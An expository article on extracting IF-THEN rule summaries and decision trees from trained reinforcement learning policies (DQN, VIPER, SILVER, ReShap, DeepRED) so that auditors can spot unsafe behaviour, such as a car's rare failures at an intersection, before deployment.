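# Rule-based summaries of learned policies as a pre-deployment audit of reinforcement learning agents

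## Learned policies, rules and what an auditor wants to know

A rule summary is a short set of IF-THEN statements describing how a trained agent behaves, for example "IF another vehicle is close AND it is crossing THEN slow down". Researchers extract such summaries from agents trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The trained agent is usually a neural network, stored as a large array of numbers that a person cannot read as reasons for its actions. With a rule summary, a reviewer can read how the agent behaves and look for behaviour that should not be there before the agent goes into service.

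### A car at an intersection

In Farama's *Intersection*, a task in the open-source driving simulator highway-env, one car has to get through a junction in dense traffic. The *state* is what the car observes at a given moment: a marker of presence, a position, a velocity and a heading for each of up to fifteen vehicles, 105 numbers in all. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same task as its example and names the three available *actions* slower, idle and faster. With the default settings, these move the car between target speeds of 0, 4.5 and 9 metres per second. The simulator gives a *reward* of −5 for a collision, up to +1 for driving fast and +1 for reaching the destination. One attempt, or *episode*, lasts at most 13 seconds.

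The *return* is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, and researchers usually report its average over many episodes. Training algorithms commonly maximise the expected value of a discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where γ is a number a little below 1.

A *policy* is the agent's rule of choice, a function π from states to actions, so that π(s) = slower means that the car brakes in state s. Many algorithms reach a policy by way of *Q-values*. Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return that follows if it takes action a in state s and carries on from there. In Q-learning, as Saulières (2026) sets it out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the agent corrects the estimate after every step:

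Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one that uses the reward and the new state. After enough corrections, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

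With 105 inputs, there are far too many states for a table of Q-values, so a neural network estimates them instead. Veronese and colleagues trained their car with one such method, the deep Q-network (DQN). The network takes in the state and outputs a Q-value for each of the three actions. Suppose it outputs 3.1 for slower, 1.0 for idle and 3.3 for faster. The car accelerates because faster scores 0.2 higher than slower. An auditor can't tell from these three numbers whether the estimates are right, or which of the 105 inputs led the network to rate faster above slower.

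Training takes many thousands of steps, and developers save copies of the network, called *checkpoints*, along the way. Each audit applies to one checkpoint, and a later one may behave differently even if it scores the same. Veronese and colleagues found in two multi-agent simulations that the learned strategies kept shifting after the average return had levelled off. One simulation was of a warehouse, and the other was a game in which two agents defend a location that a third tries to reach.

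### What an average return can hide

Take an invented car that makes one decision a second and earns the full +1 for every second at top speed. In an ordinary episode it drives five seconds at top speed and arrives, for a return of 5 + 1 = 6. In one episode out of 200 a vehicle enters late from the side, and the car chooses faster where it ought to choose slower. It has driven two seconds at top speed when it crashes, for a return of 2 − 5 = −3. The average is

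(199 × 6 + 1 × (−3)) / 200 = 5.955

which is within one per cent of perfect. Now compare a second car that always brakes for nearby traffic, never crashes, and loses one second of top speed in every episode. Its average is 5. Anyone choosing between the two by return would pick the car that crashes, and would go on picking it until the penalty for a collision rose from 5 to more than 196. A short test would probably not help either. In 100 episodes the first car has about a 61% chance of not crashing at all, and then its average is exactly 6.

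In *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022) trained a DQN agent to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid without stepping into lava. The agent succeeded in 97% of episodes and averaged a return of 1.83, where the best possible was 1.9. In the remaining episodes, it sometimes got stuck on the grid and sometimes ended in the lava.

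Rarer failures are even harder to catch by sampling. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) describe a simulated humanoid that fell once in about 110,000 episodes, after training on 300,000. They also imagine a car maker for whom a single at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that its cars cause less than one accident over that distance. The return also doesn't show where an agent has trouble. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that every successful test in Cart Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a cart, produces exactly the same reward. The return therefore cannot distinguish a comfortable success from a near miss.

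All of this assumes that the reward measures the right thing, which it often does not. *Gimitest* (2026) gives the example of a spaceship agent that hits the ground at high speed because its reward puts too much weight on landing fast. Such an agent can earn a high return *because* its behaviour is dangerous. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training curves that rise while performance on the actual task gets worse. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, argues that explanations are needed because the downsides that matter in deployment are hard or impossible to include in the agent's objective, and because nobody can check every situation by hand.

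A reviewer therefore needs to see which actions the policy chooses, above all in *critical states*, where the choice of action makes a large difference to safety. A region made up mostly of such states, like a junction with traffic in it, is a *critical zone*.

### Predicates, rules, trees and rule sets

Rules need a shared vocabulary. A *predicate* is a statement about a state that is either true or false, such as "another vehicle is within 20 metres". Some methods use graded predicates, so "close" can be true to degree 0.7. For the intersection, Veronese and colleagues defined predicates for whether another vehicle is nearer or farther than a given distance, is crossing, or is in the same lane or directly in front, and for whether the agent's own car is crossing. A short program computes all of these from the vehicles' positions.

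A *rule* joins predicates to an action:

IF another vehicle is crossing AND it is within 20 metres THEN slower.

Logicians call the IF part the body and the THEN part the head. A *decision tree* arranges predicates as a series of questions, and each path through it ends in an action:

- Is another vehicle crossing?
  - No: faster.
  - Yes: is it within 20 metres?
    - Yes: slower.
    - No: idle.

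Every path can be read off as a rule, and since each answer leads to exactly one branch, the tree gives exactly one action for every state. A *rule set* is looser. It collects the conditions for one action as an OR of ANDs, a form that logicians call disjunctive normal form:

IF (another vehicle is crossing AND it is within 20 metres) OR (a vehicle is directly in front AND it is within 10 metres) THEN slower.

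The car brakes if the conditions in either bracket hold. Part of the appeal is that a reader can understand each bracket separately, without following a path from the top. But the sets for different actions may overlap, or may leave some states without any rule.

### What makes a rule summary different

A *rule summary* is a short set of rules, extracted after training, that describes a policy over many states. According to the one Veronese and colleagues obtained for their trained car, the car sets its speed mainly by its distance from the vehicles crossing the intersection, and speeds up only if none is in the way. A driving instructor could agree or disagree with that way of driving.

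Such a summary differs from a policy trained in readable form from the start, where the rules are the policy and so cannot misdescribe it. McCarthy and colleagues prefer to leave the network alone and describe it afterwards, because earlier attempts to build readable policies had reduced performance, which can itself be a safety problem. The drawback is that the description may be wrong. One can also use the extracted rules as a *surrogate policy* to drive the car in the network's place, but a surrogate that drives safely is no evidence that the network does.

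An explanation of a single decision can accurately show why a car braked at one moment and still give a reviewer no idea what the car would do a second later or in the next lane. A heat map marks the inputs that most affected the network's output, such as the vehicle on the left, but it doesn't show whether the car is braking for that vehicle or racing it.

Videos of selected moments come closest in purpose. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, uses the agent's Q-values to pick out important states and shows each with the moments before and after it. The viewer sees real behaviour, which no rule can offer, but has to guess how far each clip generalises. A rule states its own range of application, and a reviewer can check it. (The vocabulary in the field is not settled. Saulières files clips of this kind under "policy summary" and puts extracted rules and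 trees under "surrogate model".)

### Where the idea comes from

By December 1995, there were enough techniques for extracting rules from neural networks that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle published a *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. They argued that networks might never reach their full potential without some way to explain their outputs. In the same period, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network and builds a decision tree from the answers. Those networks were classifiers, whose decisions did not affect their later inputs.

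Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, applied the idea to robot controllers. Their system let a robot's human co-workers ask about its behaviour, in general or in a particular situation, and composed answers from predicates in everyday language. It worked for both hand-written and learned controllers, including deep reinforcement learning, and one stated aim was to help non-experts diagnose faults. McCarthy and colleagues built on this work, but instead of answering questions, they wanted to summarise the whole policy for safety reasons.

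Later work has found more uses for rules. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) learned rules that characterise the episodes in which an agent fails, to support risk analysis before deployment. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) mined rules from a policy and used them to find its weaknesses, and *ORCAID* (2026) extended rule extraction to continuous actions, such as how hard to press the accelerator. Rule-based work is still a small part of the field. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, up to 2024, and counted 17 that imitate a trained policy with a decision tree but only two that use a set of rules.

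### The auditor's questions

An auditor who must approve the car before it drives first wants to know what it does. A rule summary describes this in terms the auditor can read.

The auditor must then decide whether any of the behaviour the rules describe is unacceptable, and the rules alone are not enough to decide this. For example, a summary might contain the rule "IF another vehicle is crossing AND it is within 20 metres THEN faster". This is alarming if the car is still waiting to enter the junction, but if it is already in the middle, getting out of the way may be the safest choice. The rule does not distinguish between these cases. The auditor therefore needs a standard from outside the summary, and standards differ. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tested a learned driving policy with a pedestrian who walked over a crosswalk along a fixed path. The car stopped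 in 14% of cases and drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15%. In the other 71% it drove across behind them, which the study counts as yielding. An auditor using a traffic code that requires cars to stop might count most of those cases as violations too.

The last and hardest question for an auditor is how sure one can be that the description is complete. Two measures help answer it. *Action agreement* is the share of states in which the rules predict the action the policy takes, and *coverage* is the share of states to which at least one rule applies. High scores on both are reassuring about common situations but much less so about the rare choices an auditor is looking for, because a short summary leaves rare behaviour out. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) notes that its rules can miss a state, either because the procedure discards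 infrequent occurrences or because the recorded data never contained the situation. One of the rules extracted in the lava grid was that the agent turns when there is lava directly ahead. This rule matched the agent's behaviour in 99% of the cases where it applied, and in the other 1% the agent walked forward.

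## How rules are extracted from a neural policy

Most extraction methods train a second, simpler model on examples of the network's behavior. They differ in where the examples come from and in how much access to the agent they need. An auditor who has only a log of states and actions can fit rules to it without querying the network. Other methods give the network new states and record the actions it chooses, and some also use its Q-values or the activations of its inner layers. Researchers call a method *pedagogical* if it treats the network as a black box and *decompositional* if it uses the network's internals.

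### Recording choices and fitting rules

The simplest method is to let the trained agent act, record each state with the action taken, and fit a rule learner to the pairs. McCarthy and colleagues did this for their agent in the lava grid. The agent was a Rainbow DQN, a version of DQN that combines several later improvements, and it received the whole five-by-five grid as a colour image of 40 by 40 pixels, or 4,800 numbers. Rules about pixels would mean nothing to a reader, so the researchers described each state to the rule learner by whether each cell in a three-by-two block in front of the agent held lava, a wall, the goal or nothing. This allows at most 4⁶ = 4,096 different descriptions.

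McCarthy and colleagues trained three agents from different random seeds, ran each in 500 test grids it had not seen in training, and combined the 1,500 episodes into one data set. They learned the rules with Boolean Decision Rules (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018). This method only handles two-way classification, so they split the agent's choice into two stages. One rule set predicts whether the agent steps forward or turns, and a second, applied only to turns, predicts left or right.

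The learner searches for an OR of ANDs that makes few mistakes and is also short. One can write the quantity to minimise as

(mistakes ÷ records) + λ₀ × (number of clauses) + λ₁ × (number of conditions)

where a clause is one group of conditions joined by AND, and λ₀ and λ₁ set the price of complexity. Even with six cells there are 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 possible clauses, since each cell can have one of four contents or go unmentioned. Instead of listing them all, the learner starts with a few and adds a new clause when a calculation shows that it would lower the total. This technique is known as column generation.

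The penalties on clauses and conditions determine which behaviors appear in the rule list. With a penalty of 0.001 for each clause and each condition, and 10,000 records, a clause with one condition adds a penalty of 0.002, so it is included only if it prevents more than 20 mistakes. A clause with three conditions must prevent more than 40. If the agent does something dangerous in 15 of the 10,000 records, no rule for it will appear, even if the predicates could describe it exactly. An auditor can lower the penalties and accept a longer list, or count each mistake on a dangerous record several times.

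McCarthy and colleagues obtained six rules:

| Predicted action | Condition | Share of cases in which the agent did this |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | Lava ahead | 99% |
| Turn | Wall ahead | 58% |
| Turn right, not left | Wall on the left | 88% |
| Turn right, not left | Goal on the right | 100% |
| Turn right, not left | Lava ahead, and lava ahead to the right | 85% |
| Turn right, not left | Lava ahead, nothing ahead to the right, nothing on the left | 69% |

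The forward-or-turn rules predicted the agent's action correctly 80% of the time, and the left-or-right rules 84%. The F1-score for turning, which drops when rules miss turns or predict turns that did not happen, was lower, at 62%. Both turning rules apply only when an obstacle is ahead, so they miss any turn the agent makes on open ground, for example to face the goal.

The table has no rule for stepping forward. The summary predicts a forward step whenever neither turning condition holds, so the one action that can kill the agent appears only as a default. The same would happen with the car at the intersection if an auditor learned rules only for "slower", because acceleration would then have no rules of its own. Learning a separate rule set for each action that could do harm is safer.

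The 58% for walls also needs careful reading. It means the agent walked into the wall in the other 42% of cases, yet the agent reaches its goal in 97% of episodes. One likely reason is that the percentages count steps, not episodes. An agent stuck against a wall repeats its mistake until time runs out, while an agent that steps into lava ends the episode and leaves a single record. With a limit of 100 steps, ten stuck episodes could add close to 1,000 bad records, compared with ten records from ten deaths in lava. Counting steps therefore makes the 1% disagreement on lava look too small relative to the 42% on walls. Pooling may also contribute, because the rules describe three separately trained networks at once. If two of them turned at a wall 87% of the time and the third never did, the average would be 58%. An auditor should fit rules to one checkpoint at a time and look up the episodes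 behind each disagreement.

### Trees from recordings

Decision trees are the most common choice for learning from this kind of record, but other methods also work. Veronese and colleagues used inductive logic programming for their car. Other researchers cluster the records and describe each cluster in text, or mine rules to test the policy.

Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2022) note in *Sample-based Rule Extraction for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that fitting a tree to recordings works for any agent, whatever algorithm trained it, and even for one that follows hand-written rules. They used such an agent to check the method on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can get up the hill. A short hand-written policy solves it, mainly by pushing in the direction the car is already moving. They recorded an agent that followed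 this policy, fitted a tree to the recordings, and got almost the same rules back. With a neural agent nobody knows the right answer in advance, so an auditor would do well to try an extraction tool on a known policy first.

For the neural agents, the researchers ran the extracted trees as surrogate policies. Trees with three levels of questions did about as well as the networks on Mountain Car (an average return of −105 against −101), a continuous-action version of it (91 for both) and Cart Pole (200 for both, the maximum). The Cart Pole tree was simple enough for the researchers to condense by hand into a rule that pushes towards the side the pole leans to if it is rotating slowly, and otherwise towards the side it is rotating to. In a longer version of the task, this rule scored 499 out of 500, while the policy they had originally written themselves scored 488.

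The method failed on Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pole and balances it by choosing a torque anywhere between −2 and 2. The tree scored −1,241 and the network −154. A three-level tree has at most eight leaves, so it can output at most eight different torques. Deeper trees did better but were too large to read. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that the relation between state and torque is too complex for a few cuts to capture, though they do not rule out that a better description of the state would make it simple.

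### Fewer rules when several actions are equally good

An agent often has two actions that are about equally good. A rule learner that must reproduce the agent's exact choice then needs extra rules for differences that hardly matter. Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, avoid this by letting the learner choose either action. Their agent played a level of a game based on *Super Mario*, where it had to collect red coins and avoid green and blue ones. It observed the ten-by-ten grid of squares around Mario, each with 24 possible values, and chose among six actions.

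The researchers recorded 50 episodes, including the probability the agent assigned to each action. For every state, they kept all actions at least 90% as probable as the most probable one. If the agent jumps with probability 0.46 and moves right with probability 0.43, the threshold is 0.9 × 0.46 = 0.414, so the rule learner may predict either action.

The learner, an extension of a rule-mining algorithm called CN2, builds its list one rule at a time. It scores each candidate by

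(share of records covered) × (share correct among those covered − share correct over all records)

Suppose jumping is acceptable in 600 of 1,000 recorded states. A rule for jumping that covers 200 states and is right in 180 of them scores 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.06. A rule that covers 20 states and is right in all of them scores 0.02 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.008. The search favours broad rules over narrow ones, even when the narrow ones are always right, as with the lava grid.

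The result was a list of ten rules, seven of which predict a jump. One of the others has Mario move right when there is a red coin in front and a brick in a certain position. The rules have to be read in order, because each applies only when no earlier rule does. When the researchers ran the list as a surrogate policy, it played badly. Jumping is the best action most of the time, but Mario also has to move right to finish the level. Accepting only the agent's single best action made the list longer but did not improve its play.

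Coppens and colleagues therefore added a second phase. They ran the original agent again, noted which rule caused each wrong prediction, and restarted the search from that rule with more conditions. The new rules go in front of the old one as exceptions. One of them has seven conditions and predicts a move to the right where its parent rule predicts a jump. With these exceptions, the list performed about as well as the network over 50 episodes, and the original ten rules remained as an overview.

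The tolerance for near-equal actions is a risk in a safety audit because two actions can have almost the same probability and the same expected return but differ in how close they bring a car to a pedestrian. A rule that predicts the more cautious action counts as correct even in states where the agent usually takes the other one.

### VIPER: following the copy off course

All the methods so far learn from states that the original agent visits. This becomes a problem when the extracted tree has to act by itself. Suppose the network at the intersection always starts to brake 25 metres from a crossing vehicle. The recordings then contain no state in which the car is 10 metres away at full speed. If the tree brakes late just once, the car ends up in such a state. The tree has no training example for it, so its next action is close to arbitrary and may take the car even further from the recorded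 states.

Suppose the tree is wrong in 1% of familiar states and an episode has 13 decisions. If errors did not affect later decisions, the expected number of wrong decisions per episode would be 0.13. If every decision after the first error may also be wrong, the expected number can reach 0.01 × (13 + 12 + … + 1) = 0.91. The first figure grows in proportion to the length of the episode, and the second grows roughly with its square.

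Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy in 2011 under the name DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In the version that matters here, it works as follows:

1. Run the network for some episodes and record its states and actions.
2. Fit a tree to all the records collected so far.
3. Run the tree instead of the network. Record the states it reaches, and label each one with the action that the *network* would take there.
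4. Add these records to the others and go back to step 2.

When the late-braking tree brings the car to 10 metres at full speed, the network outputs its action for that state, and the next tree can learn from it. The procedure needs a simulator and a network that will accept any state as a query. It also shows an auditor how the network would act outside its usual path, although some of those states arise only from the tree's mistakes and the network might never reach them.

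Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that DAgger produces much larger trees than necessary, because it treats every wrong action as equally bad. Their algorithm, VIPER, adds a weight for each state:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's estimate of the return from s if it follows its own choice of action, and the minimum is taken over all actions. The weight is therefore the estimated loss if the tree picks the worst action. A state with two actions and Q-values of 10 and 9.8 has a weight of 10 − 9.8 = 0.2, while a state with Q-values of 8 and −12 has a weight of 8 − (−12) = 20. Before each round of fitting, VIPER draws a new training set from the records with probabilities proportional to these weights. If both states occur once in the records, the second is drawn 100 times as often on average, so errors on it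 count for more when the tree is fitted.

Bastani and colleagues use an invented corridor to show why this matters. The best policy walks left to a certain cell and then goes down to collect the full reward. A copy that always walks left differs from it only at the turn, but gets no reward. Another copy always walks right, which is wrong almost everywhere, but it reaches a reward at the far end that is almost as large. Ranking the copies by simple agreement with the best policy would put the first copy ahead, while the weighted loss puts the second ahead.

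VIPER can produce much smaller trees than DAgger. For the video game Pong, with positions and velocities as inputs instead of the image, VIPER reached a perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. Cart Pole took only three nodes. VIPER was designed to produce trees that proof tools can check quickly, and readability was secondary. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves and therefore 385 rules, which is too many for a useful summary. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions, the tree grew to 9,757 nodes and still earned slightly less reward than the network (4,014 against 4,189).

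### What the weights leave out

VIPER's weights help build a surrogate policy that performs well, but they can mislead an auditor. They come from the agent's own value estimates, so they are low in states where those estimates miss a danger. Suppose a vehicle enters the intersection late from the side and, for simplicity, the agent can only go slower or faster. The true values are 5 for slower and −4 for faster, so the correct weight is 9. An under-trained agent that has rarely met this situation might estimate 5.0 for slower and 5.2 for faster. It would then accelerate, and VIPER would give the state a weight of only 0.2. The tree learner is barely penalized for getting this state wrong, so the acceleration may never show up in the rules.

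Better training would not entirely remove the difficulty. The weights measure lost return, so a reward that penalizes collisions too lightly produces small weights around them, however accurate the estimates are. The formula also compares the best action only with the worst. For the car that preferred faster to slower by only 0.2, with idle at 1.0, the weight is 3.3 − 1.0 = 2.3. If faster is the fatal choice there, the weight does not reflect it.

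Some agents have no Q-values, only a probability for each action. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability in place of Q. If an agent chooses one action with probability 0.90 and another with 0.01, the state gets a weight of ln(0.90 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 4.5. This weight measures how strongly the agent prefers one action to another, and that preference can be strong when the choice is harmless or weak when a mistake would be dangerous.

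*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) presents an algorithm related to VIPER that has the same dependence. The algorithm fits a simple regression model and weights actions by their *advantage*, the amount by which the agent rates an action above its average for that state. It collects recordings only once, so it needs fewer resources than VIPER, but it does not relabel states that the copy reaches by mistake.

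An auditor with a simulator can get weights that do not depend on the agent's estimates, for example by restarting the simulation from a recorded state, trying each action in turn, and counting how often a collision follows. This takes much more computing time than reading off Q-values, so the auditor could limit it to critical zones such as the inside of the junction, where a wrong weight would do the most damage.

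### Shapley values, SILVER and ReShap

Another group of methods starts from *attributions*, numbers that divide the responsibility for an output among the inputs. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, give each player the average amount it adds to the team's result when it joins, taken over every order in which the players could join. For a policy, the players are the inputs and the result is the action or its probability, so a large positive value for "distance to the crossing vehicle" means that this input pushes the policy strongly towards that action.

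An exact calculation has to go through every subset of the inputs, which is 65,536 subsets for 16 inputs and about 4 × 10³¹ for the 105 inputs of the car at the intersection. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, call this amount of computation an obstacle to using these explanations and propose a faster approximation. The calculation also needs a definition of leaving an input out, since a network cannot run on a partial state. A common answer is to average the policy's output over the states the policy visits that share the known inputs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) found earlier uses of the theory in reinforcement learning to be incorrect or incomplete.

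SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao published in 2025, uses Shapley values to find the border between one action and another. For each recorded state, it computes a list of Shapley values, one per input. It sorts these lists into as many clusters as there are actions, assuming that states with similar lists lead to the same action. Then it finds *boundary points* about equally far from two cluster centres, traces them back to the states they came from, and fits a linear formula to those states. The readable policy chooses between the two actions according to which side of the resulting border a state falls on.

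The method worked for simple tasks such as Cart Pole, which has a few meaningful inputs and two actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) explains why it fails with more inputs and actions. A state can lie close to several clusters, and distance alone then no longer shows which action the agent would take. The paper's extension runs the original policy on each boundary state and uses the resulting action as the label. It fits decision trees and logistic regression as well as the linear formula.

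One test of the method used two Atari games. With one boundary point for each pair of actions, Ms. Pac-Man's nine actions gave 36 points and Road Runner's 18 gave 153, which are very few examples for learning a tree over 16 inputs. In Road Runner, the tree describing the DQN agent chose the same action as the agent in only 54.7% of states, though the tree scored slightly higher in the game. The trees were also hard to interpret because their inputs were 16 unnamed numbers that a network had produced by compressing the screen. A typical question in the Ms. Pac-Man tree is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, and nobody can judge whether that is a good reason to turn left.

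SILVER also chooses nearly the opposite examples from VIPER. It uses boundary points, which are meant to be states where the policy is nearly indifferent between two actions. When only two actions are available, their Q-values are close in these states, so VIPER gives the states almost no weight. A tree built from boundary points may therefore show where behaviour changes but be quite wrong about a situation in which the agent strongly prefers a dangerous action.

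Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, dropped the boundary points and in practice used the record-and-fit method. They ran each agent for 1,000 episodes and fitted trees and regressions to all the states it visited and the action it took in each. They still computed Shapley values, but only to show which inputs matter, not to choose the training examples.

The change helped. In Road Runner, the trees kept 98.9% of the DQN agent's return and 102.7% of the return of an agent trained with PPO, another common algorithm. The return from linear regression, which treats the action number as a quantity to predict and rounds the result, fell to almost zero. This is expected because a value halfway between action 2 and action 8 becomes action 5, which may be unrelated to either. In both Atari games, the agents trained with a third algorithm, A2C, took only one action throughout. Qian and colleagues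 set these cases aside as uninformative because any surrogate matches them. In an audit, however, a summary with one action for all situations would be an important finding.

The results for Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, are harder to interpret. The inputs are physical quantities such as speed and angle, so a reader can follow the formulas. The tree agreed with the DQN agent in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the return. Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and agreement as secondary. For an auditor, agreement should matter more, because a surrogate that earns twice as much as the network clearly does not behave like it.

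### Layer by layer: DeepRED

Decompositional methods use the network's internal activity. *DeepRED* by Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016) describes an algorithm that starts at the output and works back to the input, one layer at a time. For the last hidden layer it might find

IF unit 2 is above 0.5 AND unit 1 is at most 0.6 THEN class A.

The units have no meaning for a reader, so DeepRED next fits a decision tree that predicts from the previous layer whether unit 2 is above 0.5. It does the same for every other condition and continues back through the network until all the rules refer to its inputs. Then it merges the layers by substituting one set of rules into the next.

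Merging takes a lot of time and memory because it multiplies the number of rules. If three different rules can make unit 2 exceed 0.5, and three can keep unit 1 at or below 0.6, the single rule above becomes nine. A rule with five conditions, each of which can be met by any of ten rules, becomes 100,000. DeepRED deletes contradictory and redundant conditions as it merges, but in the tests about 46% of runs ended early because they exceeded 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours. For a network with only two small hidden layers that recognises handwritten digits, only 4 of 21 runs finished.

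When the method does finish, it can find rules that can't be learned from recordings of the network's answers alone. Zilke and colleagues built a network for the parity problem with eight inputs, in which the answer depends on whether an odd number of inputs is on. From 150 of the 256 possible input combinations, DeepRED recovered rules that were correct for all the others. A decision tree that learned only from the network's answers did no better than chance on new cases. However, the correct rules contained 1,024 conditions. On one of two artificial problems, the simple tree gave a shorter and more accurate description than DeepRED.

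Later work made the calculation faster. The review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) follows the development from CRED, an earlier algorithm for a single hidden layer, through DeepRED to REM-D, which saves memory by merging rules as soon as it finds them. REM-D's running time still grows exponentially. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, present an algorithm called ECLAIRE whose running time grows only polynomially, and whose rule sets were both shorter and more accurate than those of the older methods. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that directly predict the network's final output, then rewrites the whole IF part of each rule in terms of the inputs at once, rather than one condition at a time.

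Faster extraction does not help if the inner layers have no simple description. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) searched for rules with the best trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in several deep networks. For the inner layers, it often found no rules that were both simple and accurate enough.

These algorithms were designed for classifiers. DeepRED starts from the rule that an output above 0.5 means membership of a class, which makes no sense for Q-values, since they can be numbers like 3.3. Engelhardt and colleagues point out that using DeepRED would first require training another network that outputs actions directly, which adds a further copy that may differ from the original. ECLAIRE takes the highest output as the network's answer, so it should carry over more easily to a DQN, but its paper reports tests only on classification tasks.

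In *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoid extraction by training an agent whose Q-values are sums of weighted rules instead of the output of a neural network. Auditors who receive a finished neural network don't have that option. The other methods they can use depend mostly on what the developer is willing to share.

| Method | Access needed | Form of output | Actions and states handled | Main weakness |
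|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean rules from recordings | Log of states and actions | OR of ANDs for each yes-or-no choice | Discrete actions; states described by hand-made predicates | Rare behaviour gets no rule |
| Decision tree from recordings | Log of states and actions | Tree | Discrete actions, simple continuous ones; numerical states | Fine continuous control needs trees too large to read |
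| Rules with sets of actions (Mario) | Log with action probabilities or Q-values; simulator for refinement | Ordered list of rules with exceptions | Discrete actions; states made of named objects | Near-equal actions count as the same, even if one is less safe |
| VIPER | Network to query, simulator, Q-values or action probabilities | Tree | Discrete actions, continuous ones with very large trees; numerical states | Little weight on dangers the agent has not learned |
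| SILVER and its extension | Recorded states, network to query | Linear formula; the extension adds trees and logistic regression | SILVER: two actions, few inputs. Extension: up to 18 actions, images | Very few training examples |
| ReShap | Recorded states and actions, network to query for Shapley values | Tree or regression | Discrete actions; images or numerical states | Features taken from images have no names |
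| DeepRED | Network weights and example inputs | IF-THEN rules over the inputs | Classifiers; a Q-network needs conversion first | Number of rules explodes when layers merge |

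## What the rules can and cannot express

Extraction methods build rules from the inputs or predicates they receive. If none of these describes a situation, no rule can mention it, however long the log is and however well the learner works. An auditor therefore has to check this vocabulary before reading the rules.

### How a fault disappears

Suppose a log contains 1,000 states in which another vehicle is crossing within 20 metres of the car. In 900 of them, the car is approaching the intersection and always chooses "slower". In the other 100, it is already inside the intersection. It is stationary in 60 of these and chooses "slower", but in the remaining 40 it is moving at 4.5 metres per second and chooses "faster". An auditor would want to know about these 40 states, even if accelerating turns out to be a sensible way to clear the intersection in some of them.

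If the learner predicts the car's most frequent action for each description, the result depends on which predicates it has besides "a vehicle is crossing within 20 metres":

| Extra predicates | Rule that covers the 40 accelerations | Correct in |
|---|---|---|
| None | IF a vehicle is crossing within 20 metres THEN slower | 960 of 1,000 states |
| Inside the intersection; speed low or high, divided at 5 m/s | IF a vehicle is crossing within 20 metres AND the car is inside AND its speed is low THEN slower | 60 of 100 states |
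| Inside the intersection; speed 0, 4.5 or 9 m/s | IF a vehicle is crossing within 20 metres AND the car is inside AND its speed is 4.5 m/s THEN faster | 40 of 40 states |

With the first vocabulary, the rules describe a careful driver and show 96% agreement with the policy. Allowing longer rules would not help, because the vocabulary gives the same description to states in which the car acts differently. Adding a term for the intersection is not enough either if "low" speed covers both standing still and rolling.

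A DQN that acts without random exploration always takes the same action in the same state, so if two records have the same description but different actions, the vocabulary must be missing something that the network responds to. An auditor can count these conflicts before learning any rules and look at the records behind them. This check only works for situations that occur in the log.

### Predicates for real traffic

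*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) uses eleven predicates to describe 830 recorded drives from nuScenes, a public data set of city driving. One predicate gives the car's position along its lane, with a separate value for being inside an intersection. Another sorts speed into stopped, slow, medium and high. Together they can express acceleration inside an intersection. The predicates can't express acceleration towards a crossing vehicle, because a single yes-or-no predicate covers moving cars, debris, traffic cones and rubbish bins ahead without distinguishing between them. That predicate also counts an object only if at least 60% of it is visible, so the description leaves out a van half hidden behind a parked lorry.

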